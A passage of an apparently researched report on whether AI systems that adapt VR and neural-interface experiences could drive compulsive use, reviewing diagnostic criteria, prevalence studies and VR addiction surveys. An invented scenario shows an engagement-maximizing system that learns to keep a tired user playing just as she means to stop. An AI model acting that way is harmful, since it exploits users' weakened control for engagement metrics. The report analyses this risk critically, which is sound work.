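# Compulsive use risks when AI systems control immersive and neural interface experiences

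## What compulsive use is and how an adaptive system could feed it

Compulsive use is use that a person struggles to limit and continues despite harm. Researchers have described it in video game players since the early 1980s, and they now also study it in social media, shopping and other activities. A newer worry is AI systems that control an immersive experience, such as a virtual reality (VR) game. Such a system could sense how a user reacts, infer what drives the reaction, and change the game while the person is still playing. With neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or alter nervous system activity, it could in principle act on the brain directly.

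Researchers don't yet know whether such a system would make compulsive use more common or more severe. Most of the evidence comes from one part of the system at a time: games on ordinary screens, headsets, text chatbots, or electrodes implanted to treat disease. Knowing how compulsive use differs from heavy use, and how an adaptive system works, helps in judging how far that evidence applies.

### Compulsive use and heavy use

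The best-known clinical definition covers games only. The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises a diagnosis called gaming disorder in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out three criteria:

- The person has impaired control over gaming.
- Gaming takes increasing priority, until it comes before other interests and daily activities.
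- The person carries on, or plays more, despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also significantly impair family life, education, work or another important area, and it has normally been evident for at least 12 months. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that clinicians can accept six months in severe cases. Frequent play alone does not qualify, and cravings are only supporting evidence.

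Compulsive use is broader than gaming disorder. Someone could spend three months struggling to put a headset down, lose sleep as a result, and still not meet the definition of gaming disorder. The diagnosis also doesn't obviously fit a person who cannot leave a virtual companion or a social world with no game in it. Gaming and gambling are the only two behavioural addictions recognised in ICD-11, according to *Treating Behavioral Addictions With Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality* (2026), a review of VR treatments.

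Time spent gaming is a poor guide to whether the use is compulsive. *The Role of Context in Online Gaming Excess and Addiction* (Griffiths, 2009) describes two men who both reported playing for up to 14 hours a day. The first was 21, single and unemployed, and played World of Warcraft. He had few commitments, most of his social life was online, and he reported no harm. When he found a job and a girlfriend, he almost stopped playing. The second was a 38-year-old accountant with a wife and two children. Over 18 months, his EverQuest sessions grew from three or four hours an evening to as many as 14 hours a day. He called in sick to play and tried several times to quit, but never lasted more than a few days. After his employer fired him and his wife left, he played all day, partly to forget the problems that playing had caused.

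Griffiths judged that only the second man was addicted. These are two self-reported cases, so they illustrate the distinction without showing how often it matters. Musetti and colleagues summarise a larger study that found a similar distinction. Its "passionate" gamers played more than four hours a day and showed little psychological maladjustment, while a "preoccupied" group had high anxiety and depression but did not play excessively. The most impaired group played more than six hours a day, so playing time is relevant, but it doesn't by itself show whether someone is addicted.

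This is a problem for any company that uses engagement to guide its decisions, meaning measured use such as time spent, sessions, return visits or spending. A company looking only at hours played would have rated Griffiths's two men as equally good customers.

### The six components

Many researchers describe behavioural addictions using six components, which are separate from the WHO's diagnosis. Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, defines each one and counts any behaviour that shows all six as an addiction. *Hooked on the metaverse?*, a survey of 754 frequent VR users, adapted a gaming questionnaire that turns the components into plain questions.

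| Component | What it means, after Griffiths | What the survey asked VR users |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity becomes the most important thing in the person's life and dominates their thinking | Did you think about VR all day? |
| Mood modification | The person uses it for a high, or to escape or go numb | Did you use VR to forget real life? |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect on mood | Did you spend more and more time in VR? |
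| Withdrawal | The person feels irritable, low or unwell when unable to do it | Did you feel bad when you could not use VR? |
| Conflict | It causes trouble with other people, with other activities or within the person | Did you fight with others over your time in VR? |
| Relapse | The person returns to old patterns after a period of control | Did others try and fail to reduce your VR use? |

The components are not equally informative. Many researchers treat salience and tolerance as peripheral because keen, healthy users report them too. Musetti and colleagues cite a sample in which 77.3% of regular gamers met the salience criterion. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* tested two popular questionnaires and found that a model fitted the answers better when it separated those two components from the rest. The wording of the questions may be part of the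 problem. Griffiths uses "salience" to mean a preoccupation that crowds out the rest of life, but a question about thinking of VR all day could also catch someone who is merely excited about a new game.

The WHO puts impaired control first, whereas Griffiths classes it under conflict and argues that addiction does not require it. The argument rests on workaholics, some of whom do not want to work less and so never make a failed attempt to cut down. Griffiths concedes that they might well fail if they tried, so the lack of failed attempts is suggestive at best. This matters for adaptive systems because a system that kept its users content might also keep them from testing whether they could stop. Harm to sleep, work or relationships could then appear well before any failed attempt to quit.

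### Wanting and liking

Wanting is the drive to seek an experience, and liking is the pleasure it gives. They usually occur together, but a person can want an experience without liking it. For example, someone might open an app ten times in an evening without enjoying it.

The psychologists Robinson and Berridge base a theory of drug addiction on this split between wanting and liking (*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, 2024). They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more reactive, particularly to cues such as the sight of the drug, while liking stays the same or falls. The change can last for years after the person stops using the drug. In one study they cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder over ten years reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

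The separation of wanting from liking is a warning sign because people's choices no longer reliably show what they enjoy. While the two move together, a user's return visits are decent evidence that they enjoy the product. Once the two separate, the user may keep returning because they want the product more than they enjoy it. Usage records look the same in both cases, so a company would have to ask people whether they enjoyed the time, or whether they had meant to spend it.

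Robinson and Berridge also argue that addiction can be compulsive even though people with addictions sometimes resist and respond to incentives, which some theorists take as evidence that it never is. They compare it to starvation, where a person can refuse food once or twice, but few could refuse it every time. In their words, a compulsion of this kind "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it." On this view, a user who sometimes logs off easily may still have a problem with compulsive use.

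They proposed the theory for drug addiction, but now think it also fits some people with behavioural addictions such as gambling, mainly because brain imaging shows similar reactions to cues. Extending it to an AI-controlled headset game is a further step that is only plausible for now.

### The closed loop

A closed loop is a system that measures a user's response, changes what it does, and measures again. A thermostat is the simple case. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Adaptation to Intelligence*, reviewed more than 142 studies of personalised VR and broke such systems into five stages, from collecting input to evaluating feedback. In slightly plainer terms:

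1. The system measures the user. A headset can record movement, posture and gaze. Extra sensors can add heart rate, sweat on the skin, or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.
2. It infers a state, such as boredom or fear, or a motive, such as company or escape.
3. It chooses the change that it predicts will do most for its objective, the quantity that its designers built or trained it to increase.
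4. It presents the change, for example a harder opponent, a new room or a different voice.
5. It measures again and uses the result to correct its next guess.

The second stage is less reliable than it sounds. Lin, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* that a raised heart rate may signal anxiety in a therapy session and excitement in a game. Motives are even harder to infer. Griffiths separates people who love an activity for itself from people who use it to escape other problems, and both groups could behave identically for hours.

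The same loop can calm a stressed patient or pace a lesson for a slow learner, so it is not harmful in itself. Its effect on a user depends a great deal on the system's objective.

### One cycle with one user

Dana, an invented user, is playing a cooperative building game in a headset at 11:40 on a Wednesday night. The system's objective is to maximize the number of minutes she plays.

Dana has looked at the exit menu twice in a minute, and her hands have slowed. Earlier she told another character that she'd had a bad day at work. From this the system estimates that she is about to leave. It also estimates a 70% chance that she came for company and a 30% chance that she came for a challenge.

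It has two changes available. A friendly character could walk over and ask for help with a bridge, which it predicts would hold her for 25 minutes if she wants company and 5 if she wants a challenge. A harder level would hold her for 2 minutes in the first case and 30 in the second. The expected gains are:

- friendly character: 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19 minutes
- harder level: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4 minutes

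So the character walks over. Dana looks away from the menu and stays another 35 minutes. The system records a success and raises its estimate of how likely company is to keep her there. It has no record of her alarm at six the next morning, because nobody gave it that data or a goal that required it.

One late night is not compulsive use, and Dana may have enjoyed it. The concern is that over hundreds of cycles, the system would get better at spotting when she means to stop, which is when her control over her use matters most. If her life got worse and she played more to escape it, as Griffiths's accountant did, the system would count her rising hours as further success. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the system having any concept of addiction.

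However, a system that models Dana more accurately might simply give her a better evening, and she could become a heavy user of something she likes without having a problem. Most people who play games never develop gaming disorder, and an adaptive system might not change that. Much depends on whether the extra minutes come from liking or from wanting, and a system that measures only minutes can't distinguish the two. With a different objective, such as getting Dana to bed when she planned, the system could use the same gaze data to offer her a good place to save.

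### What exists today

Several parts of the loop are already on sale. Headsets track movement, and Li and colleagues describe body sensors moving from bulky laboratory equipment to wearable consumer devices. Musetti and colleagues describe algorithms in commercial games that collect data on how an individual plays and adjust the game to increase engagement and playtime. These algorithms use mostly behavioural data, such as clicks and wins, and do not need data from body sensors.

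Headset systems that respond to the body are mostly research prototypes. Lin and colleagues found 82 papers on systems that read bodily or brain signals, interpret them as emotion and feed the result back to users. Li and colleagues describe a horror game that comes close to the full loop. Its designers used EEG and skin signals to estimate players' engagement and stress, and changed the difficulty to match. Implants that stimulate the brain exist as medical devices, but connecting one to an entertainment system remains hypothetical.

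No published study appears to have tested a system that adapts an immersive experience to the user's responses and measured compulsive use, though a small trial could easily have been missed and a company's internal tests might never become public. The closest work covers only part of the question. *Hooked on the metaverse?* measured symptoms of addiction in people using ordinary VR applications. Most of the nine studies in *Treating Behavioral Addictions With Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality* concern VR as a treatment for gaming or gambling problems, and the review leaves harmful side effects of VR for future research. AI researchers have paid little attention to addiction, even with chatbots. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found two on addiction.

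A proper test would randomly assign people to an adaptive or a fixed version of the same virtual world and follow them for months, because a single laboratory session can show that someone stayed longer but not that they have lost the ability to stop.

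## Compulsive gaming: how it is measured and how common it is

Any such trial would need a way to count the people in each group who developed a problem. Estimates of how common compulsive gaming is range from well under 1% of people to more than 20%. Nearly all of this research concerns games on ordinary screens. It provides a baseline and some lessons about the difficulty of measurement, but it can't show how many people would struggle with an immersive system that adapts to them.

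### From answers to cases

In most surveys, people answer questions about their gaming, researchers score the answers, and anyone who reaches a cut-off counts as a case. These cases are probable, not diagnosed, because no clinician has examined the respondents.

The questions follow different definitions. WHO requires all three of its criteria. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of "internet gaming disorder", such as withdrawal, lying about play and playing to relieve a bad mood. It requires any five, so two people could both qualify while sharing just one symptom.

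Cut-offs also differ, even for the same questionnaire. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026) compare ten questionnaires in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, which draws on 51 reviews of research on young people. The most widely used, the IGDS9-SF, has nine questions answered from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), so scores run from 9 to 45. They list its cut-off as 36. *Autistic Traits and Attention-Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder Symptoms*, an online survey of 4,260 members of gaming communities, used a cut-off of 21, and 29.67% of the gamers scored above it. Someone who answered 3 to every question would score 27, above the lower cut-off but well below the higher one. On another common questionnaire, the seven-item Gaming Addiction Scale, four answers of 3 are enough to meet the cut-off.

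The measured rate of gaming problems can depend heavily on the questionnaire used. *Ontological diversity in gaming disorder measurement* (Karhulahti et al., 2022) compared four questionnaires in the same nationally representative sample of 8,217 people in Finland. The rate was 0.4% on one questionnaire and 6.9% on another, or about 33 people versus about 567. Differences in country, year or respondents can't explain the gap, because all three were the same.

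They also found strong signs that some people had given false answers out of mischief. Such people made up as much as 2.27% of respondents in an earlier gaming study that they cite. If the true rate of a disorder is 0.4%, even a small share of respondents who falsely claim every symptom could outnumber the real cases.

Honest errors have a similar effect when a disorder is rare. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 1,000 have the disorder, and that a fairly good questionnaire identifies 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

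- correctly flagged: 18 people
- wrongly flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49 people
- apparent prevalence: 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%

The true rate in this invented example is 2%, so the survey more than triples it, and almost three-quarters of its cases are mistakes.

Clinician interviews should catch many of these mistakes, but they have not settled which definition to use. In *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder*, a Chinese field study, the same clinician applied both definitions to each of 400 people. Of these, 86 met WHO's definition, 78 met the DSM-5's, and 72 met both. *Clinical Characteristics of Diagnosis for Internet Gaming Disorder*, a Korean study based on interviews with children, adolescents and their caregivers, found a much larger gap. Of its 188 participants, 73 met the DSM-5 criteria and only 12 met WHO's, according to the review *Unraveling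 the Complexity of Internet Addiction*.

Two definitions can also produce similar totals but identify different people. In *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, de Ternay, Simon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,620 young Swiss men. They counted 95 cases under the DSM-5 (3.83%) and 63 under the WHO's ICD-11 definition (2.48%), but only 30 men met both definitions.

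A trial of an adaptive game would therefore need to use the same questionnaire and cut-off for both groups, and preferably include interviews with high scorers. Even if the game doubled the rate of problems from 2% to 4%, the increase would be smaller than the difference between the rates that different questionnaires produced in Finland.

### How common it is

A widely used estimate puts the worldwide prevalence of gaming disorder at about 3%. Stevens and colleagues (2021) found 3.05% in *Global prevalence of gaming disorder*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies from 17 countries. They later removed two studies that had not measured the disorder itself, which lowered the figure to 2.96%. Kim, Son and colleagues (2022) found 3.3% in *Prevalence of gaming disorder*. The results of the studies behind these averages vary widely. *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young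 Adults in Singapore* gives their ranges as 0.16% to 21.76% and 0.30% to 17.70%.

Stevens and colleagues traced 77% of the variance in their results to the choice of questionnaire. When they kept only studies with stricter sampling, such as random samples of a population, their prevalence estimate fell to 1.96%. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.19% to 17.12%.

Most newer reviews report higher rates. *Meta-Analysis of Internet Gaming Disorder Prevalence* (Zhou, Morita and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies, most of them published since 2022, and found a rate of 6.7%. But 19 of the 22 came from Asia, where the pooled rate was 7.5%, compared with 2.6% in the three European studies. Other reviews mix gamers with the general population. *Problematic Gaming during COVID-19 Pandemic* reported an overall rate of 3.6%, averaged across groups that included gamers (8%)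 and the general population (2%).

*Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports a median prevalence of 6.2% across nine meta-analyses. The median gives every meta-analysis equal weight, so one that pooled three studies counted as much as one that pooled 84. One of the nine covered only medical students. Poon and colleagues call the result a starting point rather than a definitive figure.

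| People covered | Evidence pooled | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents and adults | 53 studies, 226,247 people | 3.05%, corrected to 2.96% | Stevens and colleagues |
| Gamers, students and general population, during the pandemic | 38 studies, 92,705 people | 3.6% | *Problematic Gaming during COVID-19 Pandemic* |
| Adolescents and adults, mostly in Asia | 22 studies | 6.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
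| Young adults | 93 studies, 149,601 people | 6.1% | Nagata and colleagues |
| Adolescents | 84 studies, 641,763 people | 8.6% | Poon and colleagues |

Journals may also be more willing to publish high rates than low ones. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method called trim and fill, which estimates what the missing studies would have found and adds them to the average. This lowered their estimate from 6.7% to 3.3%. But Nagata and colleagues describe another meta-analysis, of adolescents and young adults, in which the same method raised the estimate from 9.9% to 13.1%. These adjustments are more useful as a sign that the estimates are uncertain than as a way to correct them.

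Rates of gaming disorder seem to be higher among young people and males. Nagata and colleagues put the rate at 6–10% of adolescents and young adults, although two meta-analyses they discuss found 4.6% and 5.0%. Only 30 of the 51 reviews they covered had checked the quality of the included studies. In the corrected analysis by Stevens and colleagues, males were 2.3 times as likely as females to report the disorder.

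The rate also drops sharply when researchers ask about distress as well as symptoms. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama (2017) surveyed American adults for *A prospective study of the motivational and health dynamics of Internet gaming disorder*. Among those who had recently played online games, 1.49% reported at least five of the nine symptoms, but only 0.38% said that gaming had caused them significant distress. Some people with a real problem may not feel or admit distress, so 0.38% could be too low. For the general population, 2–3% looks like a reasonable guess, with a higher rate among teenagers and a lower one for severe cases. A difference of a percentage point between two surveys isn't meaningful unless they measured the same thing.

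### Hours played and harm

Many older studies asked people how much they played, which people are bad at estimating. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) instead used recorded playing times, which seven publishers provided for 38,935 adults. Each person's data covered one game, such as *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* or *Gran Turismo Sport*. The players also completed up to three surveys, about two weeks apart, on their mood and life satisfaction.

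The researchers then compared each player with that player's own usual level, so that lasting differences between people would not distort the result. They estimated what an extra hour of play per day would do to well-being over the following two weeks:

- Mood would rise by about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.16.
- Life satisfaction would fall by 0.04 points on an 11-point scale, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.09.

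They calculated that an average player would need to play ten more hours a day to notice a change in mood. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, combined recorded play from two games with a survey. They reported a small positive link between play and well-being but could not determine whether playing made people happier or happier people played more.

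The reasons for playing seemed to matter more than the hours. When players rated their enjoyment of a game for its own sake one point higher than usual on a seven-point scale, their life satisfaction later rose by about 0.18 points. When they felt more pressure to play, their well-being tended to fall, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This fits the earlier distinction between liking and wanting, although the survey did not measure wanting directly.

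These are good reasons to doubt that an extra hour of gaming harms the average player, but they are much weaker evidence about compulsive use, because a small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If each extra daily hour lowered life satisfaction by one point in 3% of players and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be −0.03, almost exactly what Vuorre and colleagues found.

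The sample may also have missed many compulsive players. At most 3% of invited players responded to the first survey for any game, and those who dropped out later were younger and less satisfied with life than those who stayed. The researchers discarded recorded sessions longer than ten hours because logging errors can produce them. This is sensible for studying ordinary players, but it would also have removed the longest sessions of someone like Griffiths's accountant. The study also covered only six weeks, a short time for harms such as losing a job or a marriage to develop.

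Playing time is still related to gaming disorder. In the Swiss survey, men who played more hours each week were more likely to meet either definition, even after de Ternay and colleagues accounted for depression and anxiety. But Nagata and colleagues note that patients who play less after treatment do not always recover at school or in their social lives. An adaptive game with a strict two-hour limit could therefore still leave some users with a problem.

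### Whether problems last, and whether low mood comes first

Weinstein and colleagues surveyed their American players again six months later, and 2,316 had played online games at both times. Symptoms were moderately stable across the group, but only three people reported five or more symptoms both times. Nobody who reached that threshold and reported distress in the first survey did both again in the second.

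This encouraging result rests on very few people. If 0.38% of the 2,316 players had reported distress, that would be about nine people. People with an extreme score also tend to score closer to average the next time, even if nothing has changed. The players' average age was 49, so the result may not hold for teenagers. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier review that found symptoms were often unstable, and newer evidence that problems persist in some people. Probably many people have problems for a while and a smaller group continues to have them, but there is too little evidence to estimate the size of either group.

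Studies that follow people over time suggest that depressive symptoms often precede gaming disorder, according to de Ternay and colleagues. Nagata and colleagues summarise a review that found that symptoms of depression and anxiety before the COVID-19 pandemic predicted gaming disorder during it. They also cite research finding that the influence runs both ways, so a depressed person might play to feel better, neglect friends and sleep, and become more depressed.

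By contrast, Vuorre and colleagues found that mood had almost no effect on later playing time. A one-point improvement in mood changed play by about 0.01 hours. The two results are compatible. A bad fortnight might not make an ordinary player play more, but long-lasting depression could make it harder for a vulnerable person to stop.

Part of the link with depression comes from the questionnaires. One of the DSM-5 symptoms is playing to relieve a bad mood, and people in a bad mood have more opportunity to do that. But WHO's criteria do not mention mood, and the link in the Swiss survey held under them too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Men who screened positive for depression had 4.4 times the odds of meeting WHO's definition and 2.4 times the odds of meeting the DSM-5 definition. Anxiety was clearly linked only to the DSM-5 definition. De Ternay and colleagues suggest that some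 DSM-5 questions may pick up anxious people who play a lot without having a disorder.

Weinstein and colleagues studied a different possible cause by asking people whether they felt capable, close to others and free to make their own choices. People who lacked these feelings had more gaming symptoms six months later, and people with more symptoms had less of these feelings later. Gaming symptoms did not directly predict worse health. An immersive world that offers company and achievement might help someone who lacks these feelings, or it might replace the parts of their life that need to improve. We can't tell from surveys of existing games which effect would be larger.

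### Loot boxes and other design features

A loot box is a virtual container that a player opens, often after paying, without knowing what is inside. It might hold a rare weapon or something worthless. The worry is that, as with a slot machine, the next purchase could always win something valuable, so players have no obvious point at which to stop.

The resemblance to gambling is a good reason to study them, but the evidence that loot boxes cause compulsive gaming is weak. *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents* examines loot boxes and other in-game purchases with a cross-sectional survey, which questions people at a single time. Such a survey can establish whether buyers have more problems than other players. But at least three explanations would fit that pattern:

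- Buying loot boxes leads players into compulsive use.
- People who already play compulsively buy more of everything in the game, including loot boxes.
- A third factor, such as impulsiveness, leads people to both.

All three could be true at once. A stronger test would randomly assign players to be offered either loot boxes or the same items at a fixed price, then compare the two groups' spending, time and loss of control months later. A publisher could run it fairly easily, but would need to protect players who began to struggle.

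Evidence on other design features has the same weakness. In one Dutch study that Nagata and colleagues describe, adolescents and young adults with severe gaming problems spent more time on online games than on offline ones. Poon and colleagues suggest that strong reward structures and social competition may help explain why some kinds of game carry more risk. But players choose their games, so people already at risk may prefer games with these features.

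A standard loot box offers everyone the same odds, whereas an adaptive system could learn from each player and change the prize, the price or the timing of the offer. That could plausibly make random rewards harder to resist, but research that only compares buyers with non-buyers would not show by how much.

### The dispute over the diagnosis

In 2017, when WHO was considering the diagnosis, Aarseth and other researchers published an open debate paper against it. They argued that the research was poor, that the proposed criteria borrowed too much from gambling and drug addiction, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms. They also feared a moral panic in which doctors would treat healthy children and millions of ordinary players would be stigmatized.

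A related objection is that compulsive gaming is a way of coping with some other problem. On this view, a depressed teenager who plays all night needs treatment for depression, and a second diagnosis adds little.

Nagata and colleagues present the counterarguments. Many psychiatric conditions occur together, so gaming disorder could be real even though it overlaps with depression. Gaming that starts as a way of coping can become a disorder of its own. The impairment requirement should exclude people who just play a lot, and dismissing the concern as moral panic can trivialize serious disruption to people's lives.

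The critics' case is strongest against questionnaires. The Finnish results support their complaint that researchers are not all measuring the same thing, and Karhulahti and colleagues cite earlier work in which many people with DSM-5 symptoms had no general health problems. In Finland, the people with gaming problems had worse mental health than the general population, but their physical health was as good or better. The critics' case is weaker against a diagnosis made by a clinician who interviews someone who has clearly lost control of their gaming and is failing at school. De Ternay and colleagues report that clinicians in such settings generally say they can recognise the disorder.

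The two main diagnostic manuals still differ on whether compulsive gaming is an official diagnosis. WHO's diagnosis came into effect in 2022. The American Psychiatric Association left internet gaming disorder out of its official diagnoses in 2013, partly because the research lacked a standard definition, and the current edition of its manual still lists it as a condition for further study.

WHO also recognises "hazardous gaming", a pattern of play that may harm the player or others but falls short of the disorder. This category matters for anyone monitoring an adaptive game, because the disorder normally can't be diagnosed until the behaviour has lasted a year.

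## What virtual reality adds to the risk

Games and other activities might be harder to stop in a headset than on an ordinary screen, because they feel more real and more rewarding. This is plausible, but the main survey of VR users did not find more addiction than surveys of gamers have, and nobody appears to have published a good experimental test of it.

### How a headset produces presence and embodiment

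Presence is the feeling of being in the virtual place. A headset creates it partly by tracking the user's head and redrawing the scene from each new position, so a user who leans around a virtual pillar sees what is behind it. The headset also shows each eye a slightly different image, which gives the scene depth, and a wide field of view makes the edges of the picture less noticeable.

In an influential account, the VR researcher Mel Slater splits presence into the illusion of being in the place and the illusion that the events there are really happening. A virtual kitchen could produce the first illusion but break the second when a character walks past the user without reacting. Most research has measured only the first. An AI system that controls how characters respond might strengthen the second illusion more than the first.

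Embodiment is the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. The system tracks the user's hands and moves the avatar's hands at the same moment, so the user sees the virtual arms move as their own do. The avatar's appearance and feedback to other senses, such as touch, also affect the feeling.

Miguel Barreda-Ángeles and Tilo Hartmann, who ran the survey in *Hooked on the metaverse?*, give several reasons why presence and embodiment might strengthen reward. Earlier research links presence to stronger arousal and more enjoyment, and embodiment to more intense emotions. An idealised avatar could also offer relief to someone who dislikes their own body or life. Another possible route is flow, a state of absorbed enjoyment in which people lose track of time. A headset may add to this by blocking the view of clocks, windows and other people.

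But most of this concerns liking, and more pleasure doesn't necessarily mean a stronger compulsion to return. Users also know they are in a simulation. In a chapter of *Virtual Worlds and Well-being* (Barreda Ángeles, Amendola and colleagues, 2025), an expert report published by the European Commission, Hartmann argues that presence and this awareness jointly shape people's reactions. Someone can feel afraid at the edge of a virtual cliff while knowing they are standing on a carpet.

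### One survey, three rates of addiction

In early 2022, Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann recruited VR users through Facebook groups and Reddit forums about VR. After removing incomplete and invalid responses, they had a sample of 754 people, with an average age of 30. About 82% were male and 60% lived in the United States. They used VR for an average of 13.4 hours a week. 64% mainly played games, and 29% mainly used social platforms such as VRChat.

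The survey asked seven questions about the previous six months. Six covered the components of addiction described earlier, and the seventh asked whether people had neglected school, work or other important activities. Each answer ran from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), with 3 meaning "sometimes" and 4 meaning "often". The researchers then applied three scoring rules to the same answers:

- At least "sometimes" on all seven questions: 13 people, or 1.7%.
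- At least "often" on four or more questions: 31 people, or 4.1%.
- At least "sometimes" on four or more questions: 153 people, or 20.3%.

Three invented users show how the rules differ.

| User | Answers | All seven "sometimes" | Four "often" | Four "sometimes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 on every question | Addicted | Not addicted | Addicted |
| Ben | 4 on four questions, 1 on three | Not addicted | Addicted | Addicted |
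| Cara | 3 on four questions, 1 on three | Not addicted | Not addicted | Addicted |

Cara's total score is 15, barely above the survey average of 13.4, and a healthy enthusiast could give the same answers.

Anyone who meets either stricter rule also meets the loosest one. At most 44 people (13 + 31) met a stricter rule, so at least 109 of the 153, or 71%, counted as addicted only under the loosest rule.

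The all-seven rule, which looks the strictest, is flawed because two of the questions depend on other people. One is whether others have tried to reduce the user's time in VR, and the other is whether the user has fought with them about it. Someone who lives alone and plays every night could truthfully answer "never" to both and be excluded, however bad their problem was. None of the questions covers whether users have themselves tried and failed to cut down, which matters a lot for compulsive use.

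Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann concluded that VR was about as addictive as older media, despite earlier warnings that it might be more so. However, they compared their two lower figures, which came from frequent VR users, with estimates of 2–3% for gaming disorder in the general population, which includes many people who never play games. They also cite a survey of 1,420 gamers, which is a closer match. In that survey, 3.6% met the all-seven rule and 44.5% met the loosest rule, both more than double the VR figures. This doesn't show that VR is safer, because the two surveys recruited different people at different times.

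Self-selection probably inflated the VR figures. People who join a VR forum and answer a survey there are likely to be more enthusiastic than the average headset owner, and someone who stopped using VR because it made them sick would probably never see the invitation. But the survey could also have missed some severe cases, such as people who had quit VR and left the forums. It is decent evidence that some enthusiasts report serious symptoms, but a poor guide to how common those symptoms are among headset owners.

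### Hours and embodiment

Of the characteristics tested, only weekly hours and embodiment clearly predicted addiction under all three rules. An increase of one standard deviation in embodiment (about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4) multiplied the odds of addiction by 1.6 to 3.0. The same increase in weekly hours (12.3 hours) multiplied them by 1.8 to 2.0. Younger users had higher odds under the two four-question rules.

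The largest result for embodiment, 3.0, comes from the all-seven rule. The model using that rule had eight predictors and only 13 cases, far too few for a reliable estimate.

Presence did not clearly predict addiction in any of the models, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the survey measured presence and embodiment with only one question each. Errors tend to average out over several questions, but here one careless answer determined a person's whole score for that feeling. Random errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so embodiment could matter more than the survey suggests. They also make it hard to separate presence from embodiment. People who reported one tended to report the other (a correlation of 0.54), and each was associated with higher addiction scores when considered alone.

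The cause of the link is also unclear. Embodiment might make VR harder to leave, or hundreds of hours in the same avatar might make it feel more like one's own body. People who are unhappy with their real bodies might also both identify more with an avatar and struggle more to log off. If embodiment does contribute to compulsive use, an adaptive system could worsen it by learning which body each user finds hardest to leave, though the survey did not test this.

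### Newer studies

Some of the newer work reuses the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. He, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Analysis and prediction of addiction among virtual reality users*, again found that hours and embodiment predicted addiction. Their abstract gives a sample of 1,164, but that counts everyone who took part in the 2022 survey before exclusions. They analysed 702 of the 754 who remained. They also report results for 57 "adolescents", but the youngest person in the data was 18, so these participants must all have been 18 or 19 and their results can't support claims about children.

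The most useful addition to the original analysis concerns social VR. Under the loosest rule, 31% of people who mainly used social applications counted as addicted, compared with 14.5% of those who mainly played games. The original analysis found no clear difference under that rule after adjusting for hours, embodiment and other factors. Under the all-seven rule, it found a lower risk for social users, but this was based on only 13 cases.

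Sorting the 754 people into types helps to explain the discrepancy. A method called latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, produces three groups:

- gamers who feel little presence (28%)
- gamers who feel more presence (43%)
- social VR users, who tend to be younger, spend more hours in VR and report more presence and embodiment (29%)

Compared with the low-presence gamers, the social users scored 4.1 points higher on the addiction scale and the high-presence gamers 1.7 points higher. If social users stay in VR for so long because of their friends, adjusting for hours removes part of the effect that researchers want to find.

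Separate samples support the distinction between heavy and compulsive use. Yao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Problematic social media use in 3D?*, surveyed 464 social VR users. People with more symptoms of problematic use felt less supported by friends and family in real life, but people who simply used social VR more did not. Heavier use was associated with better mental health through the support users found in VR. This sample also came from VR forums and groups, so it may overrepresent people for whom social VR works well.

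The newest study complicates the idea that immersion draws people away from real life. *Metaverse dependency as a psychosomatic risk of immersive platforms* (Homma, Konishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 39-item questionnaire developed with users of social virtual worlds in Japan and tested on a further 260 people. Many used headsets, but some used computers or phones. People who became more absorbed in virtual environments reported more sleep problems. However, those who scored higher on avoiding real life, which included seeing less of friends and feeling low, were more distressed and less absorbed. Perhaps some wanted to escape real life but didn't find the virtual world especially gripping. The questionnaire does not directly measure loss of control, so it can't show how many people used these worlds compulsively.

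Two other surveys did find a link between presence and addiction scores. *Immersive Media-Based Tourism Emerging Challenge of VR Addiction Among Generation Z* (Saneinia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 776 users of VR tourism apps in China. *Immersive gratifications and compulsive VR media engagement* (Ahmad, Aslam and Ullah, 2026) surveyed 388 users of VR pornography and found a stronger link among people whose use had become habitual.

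Neither survey measured embodiment, so their presence scores may partly reflect it. Each measured addiction with only three questions. One question in the tourism survey asked whether people felt agitated while using the apps, although withdrawal would make them agitated when they stopped. I put little weight on either survey as evidence that presence causes compulsive use.

### The "44% more addictive" claim

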